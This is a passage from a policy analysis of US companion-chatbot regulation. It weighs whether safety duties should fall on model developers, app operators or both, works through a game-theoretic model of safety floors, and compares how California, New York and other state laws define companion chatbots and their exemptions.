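The argument from a single repair is also much stronger when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because every customer can get the improved version at once. A developer that has published the model's parameters can release a better version but cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded. An operator may also undo part of the improvement, as the experiments on fine-tuning for warmth suggest.

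### The case for binding both

If the operator and the developer each have to show that they did their own part, neither can escape by blaming the other.

Employment law has dealt with a similar problem, which Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) discuss in a later version of their paper, published under the same title in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Journalists have documented fatal crashes involving firms that deliver parcels for Amazon, and strict policies Amazon used to pressure those firms. Amazon denies liability and says the contractor is responsible. Labour regulators have responded to such arrangements with the idea of "joint employment", under which the companies that shape a worker's conditions share the duties towards that worker.

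Binding both developers and operators would duplicate work. A developer and 200 operators might all run the same set of questions about self-harm. Some of this repetition would be wasteful, but less than it seems, because testing a model and testing an app reveal different faults.

The effect on open-weight models is more serious. The developer of the model beneath Product A released it for free and may earn nothing from the app. If publishing a model meant running a safety programme for every companion app someone might build on it, some developers would stop publishing. Start-ups would then have to rent models from larger companies. That might make misuse easier to spot, but it would also let those companies control what start-ups could build. A legislator who wants to bind both operators and developers therefore has to limit developers' duties to what they can do before release.

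### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

When either of two parties could prevent an accident, lawyers and economists have a standard approach, which is to put the duty on the one that can do so at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the idea famous in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which calls this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Precautions use up money and effort, as accidents do, so society loses if the party with the higher costs takes them.

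The principle gives sensible results when one party can solve the problem alone. If Product A sends "I miss you" messages at two in the morning, its operator can switch them off at almost no cost, while the model's developer cannot. If a model readily explains dangerous methods of self-harm in all 200 apps that use it, retraining it once is probably cheaper than building 200 filters.

Binding only the operator or only the developer fails when good prevention needs work from both. To notice and act on a teenager's scattered hints about suicide, a chatbot needs a model that can recognise the pattern, which is the developer's work. The operator has to provide a record of earlier conversations and somewhere to send a warning. Even a model that can recognise the pattern is little use if the app deletes every conversation each night.

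Suppose this kind of failure causes harm worth 100 units a year. Doing its part to prevent that harm would cost the operator 10 units and the developer 20. Either part alone would prevent 30 units of harm, but both together would prevent 90.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Operator alone | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Developer alone | 20 | 70 | 90 |
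| Both | 30 | 10 | 40 |

A legislator who wanted to bind the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost would choose the operator, which would reduce the total cost to 80. Binding both the operator and the model developer would halve it again, to 40.

If the operator had to compensate victims for the remaining harm, it would gain by paying the developer to do its part, since 20 units of work by the developer would save the operator 60. A defender of the principle could answer that the operator would therefore pay, but this requires a contract between the two companies, and Product A's operator only downloaded a file. Even an operator that rents its model may be one of thousands of customers, unable to demand changes or check that the developer made them.

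Laufer would ask what each company needs to contribute to preventing harm, and how a rule for one changes what the other does. He says debates about which single company is best placed to prevent harm "miss the point".

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Laufer illustrates the problem in Fast Company Middle East with a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will do a final inspection. Laufer and colleagues turned this idea into a game-theoretic model, in which each player chooses what is best for itself and expects the others to do the same.

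The players are a developer, which makes a general-purpose model, and an operator, which adapts it for one market. (The paper calls them the generalist and the domain specialist.) Safety is a single number that starts at zero and rises as the firms invest in making harm less likely or less severe. In the full version the firms also invest in performance, but the simplest version leaves performance out and still produces the main result. It runs as follows:

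1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer (θG), the operator (θD) or both. A floor of zero means no rule.
2. The firms agree how to share the revenue. The developer gets a share δ, between 0 and 1, and the operator gets the rest.
3. The developer raises safety from zero to β₀, or walks away.
4. The operator raises it further, to β₁, or walks away. It can leave safety where it is but cannot lower it.
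5. The product earns revenue of rβ₁, which the firms share as agreed. If either firm has walked away, both get nothing.

Each firm's payoff is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own safety work:

Developer's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Operator's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Cost grows with the square of the amount of work, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.

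To find out what the firms will do, we start with the last move. With no rule, the operator keeps adding safety until another unit would cost more than the revenue it brings in. This happens when it has added (1 − δ)r/2c₁, whatever level it started from. The developer knows this and chooses its own best level, β₀ = δr/2c₀. The finished product therefore has a safety level of

β₁ = δr/2c₀ + (1 − δ)r/2c₁

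Now let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the firms split the revenue equally, so that δ = ½. Each firm adds 0.25, and the final level is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.25², or 0.0625, which leaves a payoff of 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator then sets a floor of 0.4 for the operator alone. This looks harmless, because the product already exceeds it. But the operator now has to reach 0.4 however little the developer has done, and it will do so as long as it doesn't lose money. The condition for that is

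β₀ ≥ θD − √((1 − δ)rθD/c₁)

The right-hand side is 0.4 − √0.2, or about −0.05, so the operator will comply even if the developer does nothing. The developer still earns 0.1875 if it carries on as before. But if it does nothing, the operator raises the product's safety to 0.4 by itself, and the developer collects half the revenue, 0.2, at no cost. The developer therefore does nothing, the operator spends 0.16 to earn 0.2, and the final level of safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

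The rule raised the amount the operator adds from 0.25 to 0.4, but the developer cut its own contribution by more than that increase. Without the rule, this cut would not have been worthwhile for the developer, because the operator would still have added only 0.25 and the developer's half of the revenue would have been 0.125.

The same formulas give the outcome of other rules:

| Floor | Developer's level (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer's payoff | Operator's payoff |
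|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 for the operator | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 for the developer | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 1 for the operator | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the operator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strong safety floor for the operator alone doubles the product's safety but leaves the operator with no profit, so any further expense would drive it out of business. Floors for both the operator and the model developer achieve the same safety and leave both firms better off than with no rule.

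Firms could gain from a rule that only limits their choices. Each firm pays the whole cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the operator moves last and would profit by breaking its promise, and the developer knows this. Safety floors for both firms make the promises credible.

However, covering both firms in the law is not enough by itself. If the developer's floor were only 0.1 and the operator's 0.4, the developer would drop to its minimum and the final level would again be 0.4.

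In this example, a floor for the operator alone backfires only if it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375 the developer earns more by carrying on as before, and above 0.5 the product has to become safer. Laufer and colleagues proved that every game of this form has some floor that backfires, as long as each firm gets some of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire is narrower if the developer's share is small. The 2026 paper extends the result to games with performance as well as safety, provided the firms would invest in both without a rule. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 of these games and found that floors backfired in a narrow range and with modest effects. Floors that helped both firms were more common.

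### How far the game resembles the chatbot market

Laufer and colleagues present these results as possibilities and warn against reading them as measurements or direct policy advice. Whether a law on companion chatbots would backfire depends on how closely the market matches their assumptions.

The game assumes that safer products earn more money. If users would pay nothing for safety, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, so a weak floor could not make things worse. Companion apps may be close to this case, since people tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Lawsuits and bad publicity give companies some reason to invest in safety, but perhaps not much.

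The game also assumes that two separate firms share the revenue, which neither invented product does. The developer of Product A's model gets no share, so δ is 0. It was never investing for the app's sake, so it has nothing to withdraw, and a floor of 0.4 for the operator would change nothing. With Product B, one company pays all the costs and keeps all the revenue, so on the figures above it would choose a safety level of 1 without any rule. The game best describes a companion app that rents its model from a developer and pays more as its own business grows.

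Even then, the developer probably has many other customers. In the 2026 version, it earns a share from every product but pays for its safety work only once. Suppose it serves 100 products identical to the one in the example. With no rule, it would raise safety to 25, and each operator would bring its product to 25.25. If the law set a floor for just one product, the developer would cut its safety work by about 1 per cent at most, because a less safe model would lose it revenue on the other 99. But if the law set a floor of 20 for all 100, the developer would cut its work by about a third, and every product would fall to 20. A downstream rule confined to companion apps therefore gives a large developer little to exploit, whereas one that covered every application and exempted every developer would be much more dangerous.

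The game makes two other assumptions about safety work. The first is that an operator can never make a model less safe, but in reality fine-tuning a model for affection can do so. A floor for developers would therefore guarantee less than the table suggests. The second is that the two firms' work is interchangeable, so the operator can always do what a developer leaves undone. If an operator could not repair a bad model at a reasonable price, it would have to refuse the model and the developer would lose the sale, which would make free-riding harder. Competition could have a similar effect, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, because an operator could switch to a developer that had done more.

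Finally, the game ends after one round, but legislatures can pass further laws on the same subject. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a weak law might build support for a stronger one or might persuade people that the problem is already solved. The evidence does not clearly favour either outcome.

Laufer and colleagues also draw a parallel with the years before American law protected internet companies from liability for what their users posted. A court held Prodigy liable for a harmful post partly because it employed people to moderate its service, while CompuServe, which did not moderate, was found not liable. Congress changed the law in 1996, in part because it feared that companies would stop moderating. These cases are only loosely similar to chatbot regulation, since they concerned speech and involved no safety floor.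 But they suggest a risk that developers will avoid finding out whether people use their models for companionship if a law imposes duties only on those who know.

### Who wants to bind whom

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to place a duty of care on both "chatbot developers and deployers". They would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to children when designing, developing and running a chatbot. They would also have to test for child safety and publish the results. The group expects companies to object that they are best placed to identify risks, and replies that they also have strong reasons to keep people talking. For example, leaked documents showed that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to improve "re-engagement and user retention". It adds that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they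 made to the White House in 2023.

The reply is good, and the objection is weak anyway, since knowing the most about a risk is a reason to owe a duty. The proposal's wording is a bigger problem. "Chatbot developer" could mean only the company that built the chatbot, or also the company that trained the underlying model. Product A's operator would owe the duty on either reading, but the open-weight developer would owe it only on the broader one. A duty limited to children would also do nothing for adults who come to depend on a chatbot.

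Fraser and colleagues want a broader duty on providers of companion chatbots, among which they count general assistants such as ChatGPT. Providers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in their users' best interests. They base their argument on power, since a provider profits from a user's attachment while users, families and public services deal with the consequences when it goes wrong. The duty would be open-ended because nobody can list in advance every way such a relationship might do harm.

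Companies would probably complain that they could not know what the law required until a court decided. According to Fraser and colleagues, the same complaint led the UK to turn a planned general duty for online platforms into fairly specific rules, which protect any company that follows them. They propose that regulators and companies write guidance together, and they note that courts already use ideas such as reasonableness to limit broad duties. But they don't think following the guidance should be enough to prove that a provider met its duty. Some uncertainty would therefore remain, and it would be harder for Product A's operator to handle than for a company with a large legal department.

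Their duty applies to "those who sell friendship", so it would seem not to cover the developer of Product A's model. But Fraser and colleagues do not think binding operators is enough. They praise Australia's online safety code for also placing obligations on the platforms that distribute models, and recommend that other countries do something similar.

The AI industry has no single position, because its members work at different layers. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against banning or limiting open-weight models, while the US government was considering action against Chinese ones. Mike Masnick reported in Techdirt that most of the industry supported it. OpenAI and Google were absent at first but signed within days, while Anthropic, which had released no open-weight models, did not sign. The letter was not about safety duties, but companies that build on free models have an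 obvious interest in resisting any duty that would discourage developers from releasing them. The main objection to such resistance is that nobody can recall a published model, so the period before release is the developer's best chance to find a fault. Open-weight developers can fairly reply that they cannot test for every later change, which is a good reason to limit the testing they must do but not to exempt them from it.

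Companies that run general assistants would gain from the exemptions in the state bills that Google helped to draft. Such exemptions are reasonable in principle, because a company that sells a homework helper should not have to follow rules written for romantic chatbots. But that argument is much less persuasive when millions of people also confide in the homework helper.

Other opponents of duties on developers argue that governments should regulate uses, not the underlying technology. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this case in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that the danger depends on the machine, so the law should regulate the machine rather than the motor. Governor Gavin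 Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because its duties did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

The comparison is helpful, but it does not show that the motor's manufacturer should have no duties. If a motor tends to catch fire, the blender company should stop using it and the manufacturer should fix it. A supporter of use-based regulation could reply that a model's tendency to flatter people is more like a high top speed than a fire risk, because it is dangerous in some products and harmless in others. That is partly true, since flattery does little damage when someone wants help with a poem. But a developer can know that many people will use its model for company, and it can test for that use without testing for every other use.

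According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the European Union's AI Act originally covered only systems with a specific intended purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added a section on general-purpose models, with very different obligations. They did not adapt the definition of a "serious incident", which still refers only to AI systems, although the section on models relies on it. Extending a law written for operators to model developers therefore also requires reviewing its definitions, because those that suit a finished product may not suit the model inside it.

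## Writing a legal definition of a companion chatbot

American legislators began with two ways of defining a companion chatbot. A capability-based definition, which California adopted in 2025, covers a chatbot for what it can do, whatever its operator sells it for. A purpose-based definition, which New York adopted the same year, covers a chatbot that its operator designed or marketed for companionship. Product A meets both definitions. Product B may meet only the first, because it can hold an intimate conversation over many months but its operator never advertised that. Other states have since borrowed from both approaches, and five have used broader wording than either.

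### California's definition, phrase by phrase

The definition in SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), starts with an AI system that has a "natural language interface", meaning that people use it by writing or speaking ordinary sentences. The system must also give "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". This part of the definition excludes older bots that offer a menu of buttons or return stock answers to keywords, but it includes almost any chatbot built on a general-purpose model.

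The definition's scope therefore depends mostly on the next phrase, which requires that the chatbot be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Because the test is capability, an operator cannot avoid the definition by showing that it never meant people to befriend its chatbot, or that few of them do. The phrase also sets no threshold, so read literally, it covers a chatbot that could meet the social needs of one unusually lonely person.

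SB 243 does not define "social needs". TechNet, a technology trade association, and other business groups asked whether a chatbot that conducts practice job interviews would meet them. Legislative staff responded in *Companion chatbots* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood that July. They relied on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which social needs are the human drive for belonging, usually satisfied by friends, partners and family. They wrote that an interview coach would not typically amount to that kind of relationship.

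The staff's answer is sensible, but it contains two different tests in consecutive sentences. The first limits the definition to chatbots that "seek to supplant a core relationship", which seems to be a test of purpose. The second extends it to any chatbot "designed or used in a way" that begins to fulfil emotional needs, so a product could come into scope because of how people use it. A general assistant that thousands of people treat as a partner meets the second test but probably not the first. The enacted definition uses neither test and depends only on the chatbot's capabilities.

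The definition ends with two features: "exhibiting anthropomorphic features", such as a name, a voice or a habit of talking about feelings, and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Both follow the words "including by", so it is unclear whether they are examples or requirements. "Including" normally introduces examples, and a chatbot that meets social needs in some other way might then still qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum lists them alongside the other elements, as if a chatbot needed them all. A chatbot that can comfort someone all evening but has no record of them the next day would qualify if the features are examples, but probably not if they are requirements.

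TechNet also asked whether a model can sustain a relationship just because it can draw on earlier queries. The staff replied that remembering past conversations is fundamental to how real relationships develop. That is true, but a bank's chatbot may remember them too, so memory alone is not enough to show that a chatbot can sustain a relationship.

### Whether the definition reaches ChatGPT

One passage in the legislative record helps companies that run general assistants. The committee's staff wrote that, "unlike general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini", products such as Replika and Character.AI are explicitly marketed as companions. On its own, this suggests that legislators distinguished between the two kinds of product and meant to regulate only the companions.

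Later in the same analysis, the committee's staff rejected that reading. TechNet and its allies had complained that the bill still covered general-purpose models, which they said were less likely to make people think they were human. The staff replied that the bill was about harmful emotional relationships, whether or not the chatbot deceived anyone. They cited the case of a woman who had asked ChatGPT to play an uncaring boyfriend and then fallen in love with it. They called including general-purpose models "essential". The earlier contrast described only how companies market their products.

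Fraser and colleagues give another reason to accept that reply. In research on chatbot relationships, users typically know the system is not a person and find the interactions meaningful anyway. A definition that depended on users being deceived would miss most of these users.

In September 2025 the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, repeated the contrast between companions and ChatGPT. It added the recent case of a Californian teenager, evidently Adam Raine, as an example of the danger, and reprinted TechNet's complaint that the definition covered general-purpose models. So the committee's staff and the bill's main opponents read the core definition the same way.

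In July the bill excluded only bots "used only for customer service purposes". The enacted law also excludes bots that people use only to run a company's operations, to work more productively with source material and analyse it, to do in-house research or to get technical help. It also excludes some game characters and voice speakers. TechNet's complaint appears in the same words in both analyses, so it may predate these additions. The operator of a general assistant could argue that legislators added the productivity exclusion for products like its own.

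The word "only" makes that argument difficult. On the earlier assumptions, 2 per cent of Product B's messages concern personal matters and many others are about recipes, holidays or jokes, so people don't use it only for productivity. In *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) warned clients that a bot used primarily for an excluded purpose could still fall within the law because of something else it does.

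A product that loses an exclusion is covered only if it also meets the main definition. A friendly assistant with a memory, which some users already regard as a partner, very probably meets that definition. The better reading is therefore that SB 243 covers ChatGPT and Product B. This reading is somewhat uncertain, because the staff were explaining an earlier draft and a court might not read "only" so strictly.

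Legislators did more to meet the industry's objection by cutting the duties. The July bill would have required operators to remind every user that the chatbot was not human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. The enacted law requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, and regular reminders only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator of an assistant that plainly presents itself as software therefore owes adult users little beyond a suicide-prevention protocol and some published information. A broad definition is easier to defend when it triggers such light duties. Adam's Law, a later California measure, keeps SB 243's definition. Disputes about "social needs" matter more with each duty a legislature attaches to that definition.

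### What New York's wording does to a general assistant

New York's 2025 law, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". The relationship may be intimate, romantic or platonic. The system must simulate it in three ways:

- by retaining information about past conversations and preferences, to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged
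- by asking emotional questions, unprompted, that go beyond a direct response to the user
- by keeping up a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The law joins the three criteria with "and", so it doesn't cover a chatbot that fails to meet any one of them. Product B retains information and discusses personal matters, but it is less clear whether it asks unprompted emotional questions. Suppose a user mentions that her father is in hospital and asks for help with an email to her manager. Product B drafts the email and then asks how she is coping. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that question was "unprompted", because it goes beyond her request but she raised the subject.

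An operator could make sure the law doesn't cover its chatbot by instructing it never to ask such questions. The chatbot would keep its memory and its intimate conversations, so someone who confides in it every night might hardly notice the change.

The word "designed" is open to a second dispute, because the operator of Product B can say that it designed a tool for any task. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, a commentary by lawyers, reads the definition as including chatbots that act as companions as well as those designed to be companions. That reading would protect more people, but it makes the word "designed" almost redundant. A court might choose a position between the two and infer the design from the operator's choices. If a company trained its model to be warm, added long-term memory and knew that many users had fallen in love with it, its claim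 to have designed a neutral tool would be much weaker.

A product that meets the main definition can still qualify for an exclusion. New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. This exclusion depends on the operator's main purpose and its advertising, whereas any other use can defeat the exclusion under California's wording. The 98 per cent of Product B's messages that are not personal therefore count in its favour in New York. If the operator sells Product B mainly as a tool for work, New York's law will probably not apply, even if 50 million people confide in it each week. The exclusion is less certain for an assistant advertised for cooking, travel and practising difficult conversations, although a good lawyer could describe most of those uses as efficiency improvements.

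New York's exclusions for customer service and for a business's internal tools use "solely", which is about as strict as California's "only". The looser "primarily" appears only in the exclusion that the provider of a general assistant would want to rely on. Fraser and colleagues write that California's law closely follows New York's. This is fair for the notices and crisis protocols, but the two laws differ a great deal in how they apply to general assistants.

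### Twelve state laws on a scale

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Most of the laws' definitions require human-like features and a relationship that lasts over several conversations, but five require neither. The table lists the definitions from narrowest to widest.

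| What the law requires of the chatbot | States |
|---|---|
| A design that simulates a relationship through listed behaviours | New York, Oregon |
| The capability to meet social needs, including through human-like features and a lasting relationship | California |
| Human-like features and a lasting relationship | Georgia, Hawaii, Rhode Island, Washington |
| Simulation of human conversation and interaction | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska |

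Oregon's law lists almost the same three behaviours as New York's. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that the Oregon law also excludes certain software for education, patient care, financial services, productivity and information analysis, among other uses. The provider of a general assistant could therefore argue that its product falls outside the narrow definition or within one of the many exclusions.

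The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) copies much of California's definition but drops the phrase about social needs. A chatbot with human-like features qualifies if it can sustain a relationship, whether or not that relationship meets anyone's needs.

The drafters also made the exclusions depend partly on how a bot behaves. A customer-service bot loses its exclusion if it both sustains a relationship and produces output likely to move the user emotionally, but a voice speaker loses its exclusion if it does either, because the drafters used "and" in the first clause and "or" in the second. A speaker that remembers a family's conversations could therefore fall within the law, while an airline's bot that remembers conversations just as well would be excluded unless its output was also likely to move users emotionally. The drafters may have intended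 this difference, since people live with a speaker, or it may be accidental.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly Washington's law applies. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* argues that the legislature wanted a narrow definition, citing the number of exclusions. A commentary on LexBlog describes the law's scope as arguably broader than Oregon's. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists "general virtual assistants" among the excluded products, which would exempt Product B. But the law mentions virtual assistants only in its clause on stand-alone voice devices, which does not cover an assistant on a website or phone.

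The broadest wording is much simpler. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* covers software that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". It does not mention memory, emotion or relationships, so both Product A and Product B appear to qualify. Product B's operator could still argue that its product does not "primarily" simulate conversation, because it mainly finds information and writes code, and conversation is how people operate it. This argument is weak for a chatbot but would be stronger for an agent that spends an hour booking a holiday after a single instruction.

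The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026) began with nearly identical wording. According to the official summary of the enacted law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the simulation must also be "adaptive", which presumably excludes bots that recite a script.

The count of twelve depends on which laws qualify as companion chatbot laws. In June, *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted eleven states, not yet including Hawaii. By August, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states. It adds Maine, New Hampshire, Utah and a second New York law because it also covers laws on chatbots in general and on mental health chatbots. By November, the Forum had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states that year.

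### The exemption for chatbots inside another service

When a definition covers almost every public chatbot, who has duties depends on its exemptions. Tobey and colleagues found that every state but Hawaii exempts business uses or other narrow functions. In several states, companies have sought another exemption that could matter far more.

In September 2026, NPR reported that Google was helping to draft chatbot laws around the country, and that some of the laws already in force or due to take effect would exempt most of the popular chatbots. The bills largely follow SB 243, which consumer advocates already considered friendly to the industry. NPR's investigation opened with Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother who asked the state's legislators to make chatbots safer for children. Her daughter Juliana started talking to chatbots at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. Records on Juliana's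 phone showed that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn her into sexual conversations, and that she had later confided in another of the company's chatbots about severe mental health problems. Character.AI settled with the family in January 2026.

In March, Transformer compared the wording of bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska, and found that all but Georgia's exempted a chatbot housed within another service. It said the exemption might benefit Meta and Google's popular chatbots. Meta AI is available inside WhatsApp and Instagram, and Gemini inside Gmail. The exemption would do less for ChatGPT, which most people open as a standalone product, or for Character.AI, the company in the Montoya case.

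A help box in a spreadsheet program probably deserves an exemption, since users are unlikely to become close to it. But this exemption depends on where the chatbot is offered. The law applies to Product B on its operator's own website, but it may not apply if the operator puts the same chatbot, with the same memory and manner, inside a messaging app. Teenagers might well confide more readily in the messaging-app version, because they already use the app to talk to their friends.

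Transformer reported that Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and that a Google representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemption or the company's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that includes Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen any model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" as it worked with legislators on individual provisions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, alleged that lobbyists supply whole bills and use other organisations to create an appearance of local support. Transformer's evidence shows that Google influenced the wording, but not who wrote the first draft.

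Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* argues that the federal government can handle the consumer safety issues chatbots raise through existing laws, amended in places, without a new regulatory regime. That would be an argument against any special definition of a companion chatbot, but it does not explain why a chatbot inside another service should have lighter duties than one on its own website.

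Arizona's governor vetoed the bill with the exemption, and Nebraska passed a different bill. Hawaii's bill contained the exemption in March, but Tobey and colleagues found no exceptions of any kind in the enacted law, so legislators must have removed it. In Colorado, someone familiar with the talks told Transformer that amendments to remove such exemptions might be coming, and the official summary of the final law does not mention an exemption.

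### Six products under three definitions

Four more products help to show how the definitions work in practice:

- An airline's customer-service bot answers questions about bookings and remembers a passenger's past flights.
- A blacksmith in a fantasy game, run by a general-purpose model, talks about swords and quests.
- A kitchen speaker plays music, sets timers and remembers what family members have told it.
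- An algebra tutor remembers what a pupil found hard last week and offers encouragement.

The table assumes that Product A's companion asks users about their feelings without being prompted. "Disputed" marks cases where competent lawyers would probably disagree.

| Product | California | New York | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, a companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Product B, a general assistant | Probably covered; disputed | Probably not covered; disputed | Probably covered; disputed |
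| Customer-service bot | Not covered | Not covered | Covered unless an exception applies |
| Game character | Disputed | Not covered | Covered unless an exception applies |
| Voice speaker with memory | Disputed | Probably not covered | Covered unless an exception applies |
| Tutoring bot with memory | Disputed | Probably not covered; disputed | Covered unless an exception applies |

New York's law is the clearest about which products it covers, partly because it leaves out five of the six. Colorado's core wording is also easy to apply, so the disputes are about its exceptions. California has the most disputed cases because its test and its exclusions both depend on what a chatbot is capable of.

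California excludes a game character only if it "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation unrelated to the game. A character with scripted lines easily meets this condition, but one that runs on a general-purpose model rarely can, because a determined player will sometimes talk it into changing the subject. Suppose players have a million conversations a month with a blacksmith character, and one in 10,000 strays into an excluded topic. Even if the operator considers that an excellent filter, a plaintiff would cite the 100 stray conversations as proof that the character can discuss those topics. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Amendment to S.B. No. 1297* (2026) uses "does not discuss", which at least directs a court to the character's actual conversations.

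It is unclear whether California's definition covers the speaker, because the law excludes only devices that neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. The speaker might fail the first condition because it has memory, and the second because it has a sympathetic voice. Even then, the plaintiff would have to show that the speaker can meet somebody's social needs, which is plausible for an elderly person living alone but much less plausible for a family that uses it as a kitchen timer.

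California's definition has no exclusion for education, and Crowell & Moring think a "study buddy" that encourages students and keeps up a continuing dialogue could qualify. Under the committee's reading of "social needs", such a tutor probably would not, since few pupils want an algebra tutor to replace a friend. In New York, a tutor that often asks whether the pupil is feeling anxious comes closer to meeting the definition, although its operator could still say it never designed the tutor to simulate a relationship.

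Washington's legislators excluded "narrowly tailored" tools for school or instructional settings that serve only curriculum goals and offer no open-ended companionship. The algebra tutor would qualify if it keeps to algebra, but it would lose the exclusion, probably rightly, if it also discussed a pupil's parents' divorce.

### Common drafting failures

A definition that covers too much imposes costs on products that are unlikely to cause the harm. Crowell & Moring says SB 243 might cover shopping assistants that remember a customer's tastes and bank chatbots that help people with stress about money. Someone injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 for each one, so a cautious shop might remove its bot's memory, which would make the bot worse without making anyone safer. How much this matters depends on the duties. A shop can cheaply add a crisis line to its bot, and the occasional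 customer may need it, but requiring a full testing programme would be hard to justify.

A definition that is too narrow can do more harm than one that is too broad, because the products it misses may be the largest. If New York's law leaves out Product B, it misses most of the conversations it was meant to cover, even if Product A is riskier per user.

Operators can also try to escape the definition by relabelling a product. Suppose Product A's operator renames its app a "personal productivity coach", puts a to-do list on the first screen and leaves the affectionate persona as it was. The app should still be covered in California. In New York the operator would have to show that it designed and marketed the app primarily for efficiency, so a relabelling this crude should fail. A more careful one might succeed, since the operator writes the design documents that a court would read. Crowell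 & Moring advised companies worried about SB 243 to consider limiting what their chatbots can do or "clearly documenting" customer service or technical support as the primary purpose. The second measure mostly changes the paperwork rather than the product, and it would be more useful under New York's "primarily" than under California's "only".

Bills on therapy chatbots offer one way to make it harder for operators to avoid a law by relabelling their products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) contrasts two kinds of bill. Those in Alabama and Oklahoma cover systems intentionally designed or modified to provide counselling. Those in Pennsylvania and Louisiana cover systems that simulate a therapist's conversation and give the user a reasonable belief that they are receiving mental health treatment. A companion law could similarly ask whether a reasonable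 user would come to treat the chatbot as a friend or partner. The operator's label would then be one piece of evidence among several. The test should not ask whether the user believes the chatbot is human, because most people who grow attached to one know that it is not.

Products can also come within the definition as they change. The algebra tutor might launch in January without a memory. Its operator might then add one in March, a warm voice in June, and in September a message asking pupils how they feel about the new school year. No single change looks like a decision to build a companion, but by September the tutor would have the behaviours on New York's list, or something close to them, and its operator may not have looked at the definition since January.

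A product can drift into scope without any decision by the operator. If a company rents its model, the developer may release an update that makes the chatbot more affectionate or more likely to ask personal questions. A drafter can reduce this problem by requiring operators to check whether the definition covers them whenever they add memory, voice or unprompted messages, or change the model. The check would cost little and would stop operators from relying on an assessment of an earlier version of the product.

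The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) calls for objective tests based on concrete product features. A small operator could apply such tests without a lawyer, but they are also the easiest to avoid. New York's definition, for example, covers only chatbots that ask unprompted questions, so an operator can remove that feature and keep the rest. Vaguer wording such as "sustain a relationship" is harder to avoid but also harder to apply. A drafter could combine the two approaches by listing features that create a presumption that a chatbot is covered, and letting the operator rebut it with evidence of how people use the chatbot. Changing Product A's label would not be enough to rebut the presumption, but the airline could do so by producing a month of conversations about luggage.

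## Setting the boundary by service, feature, age or size instead

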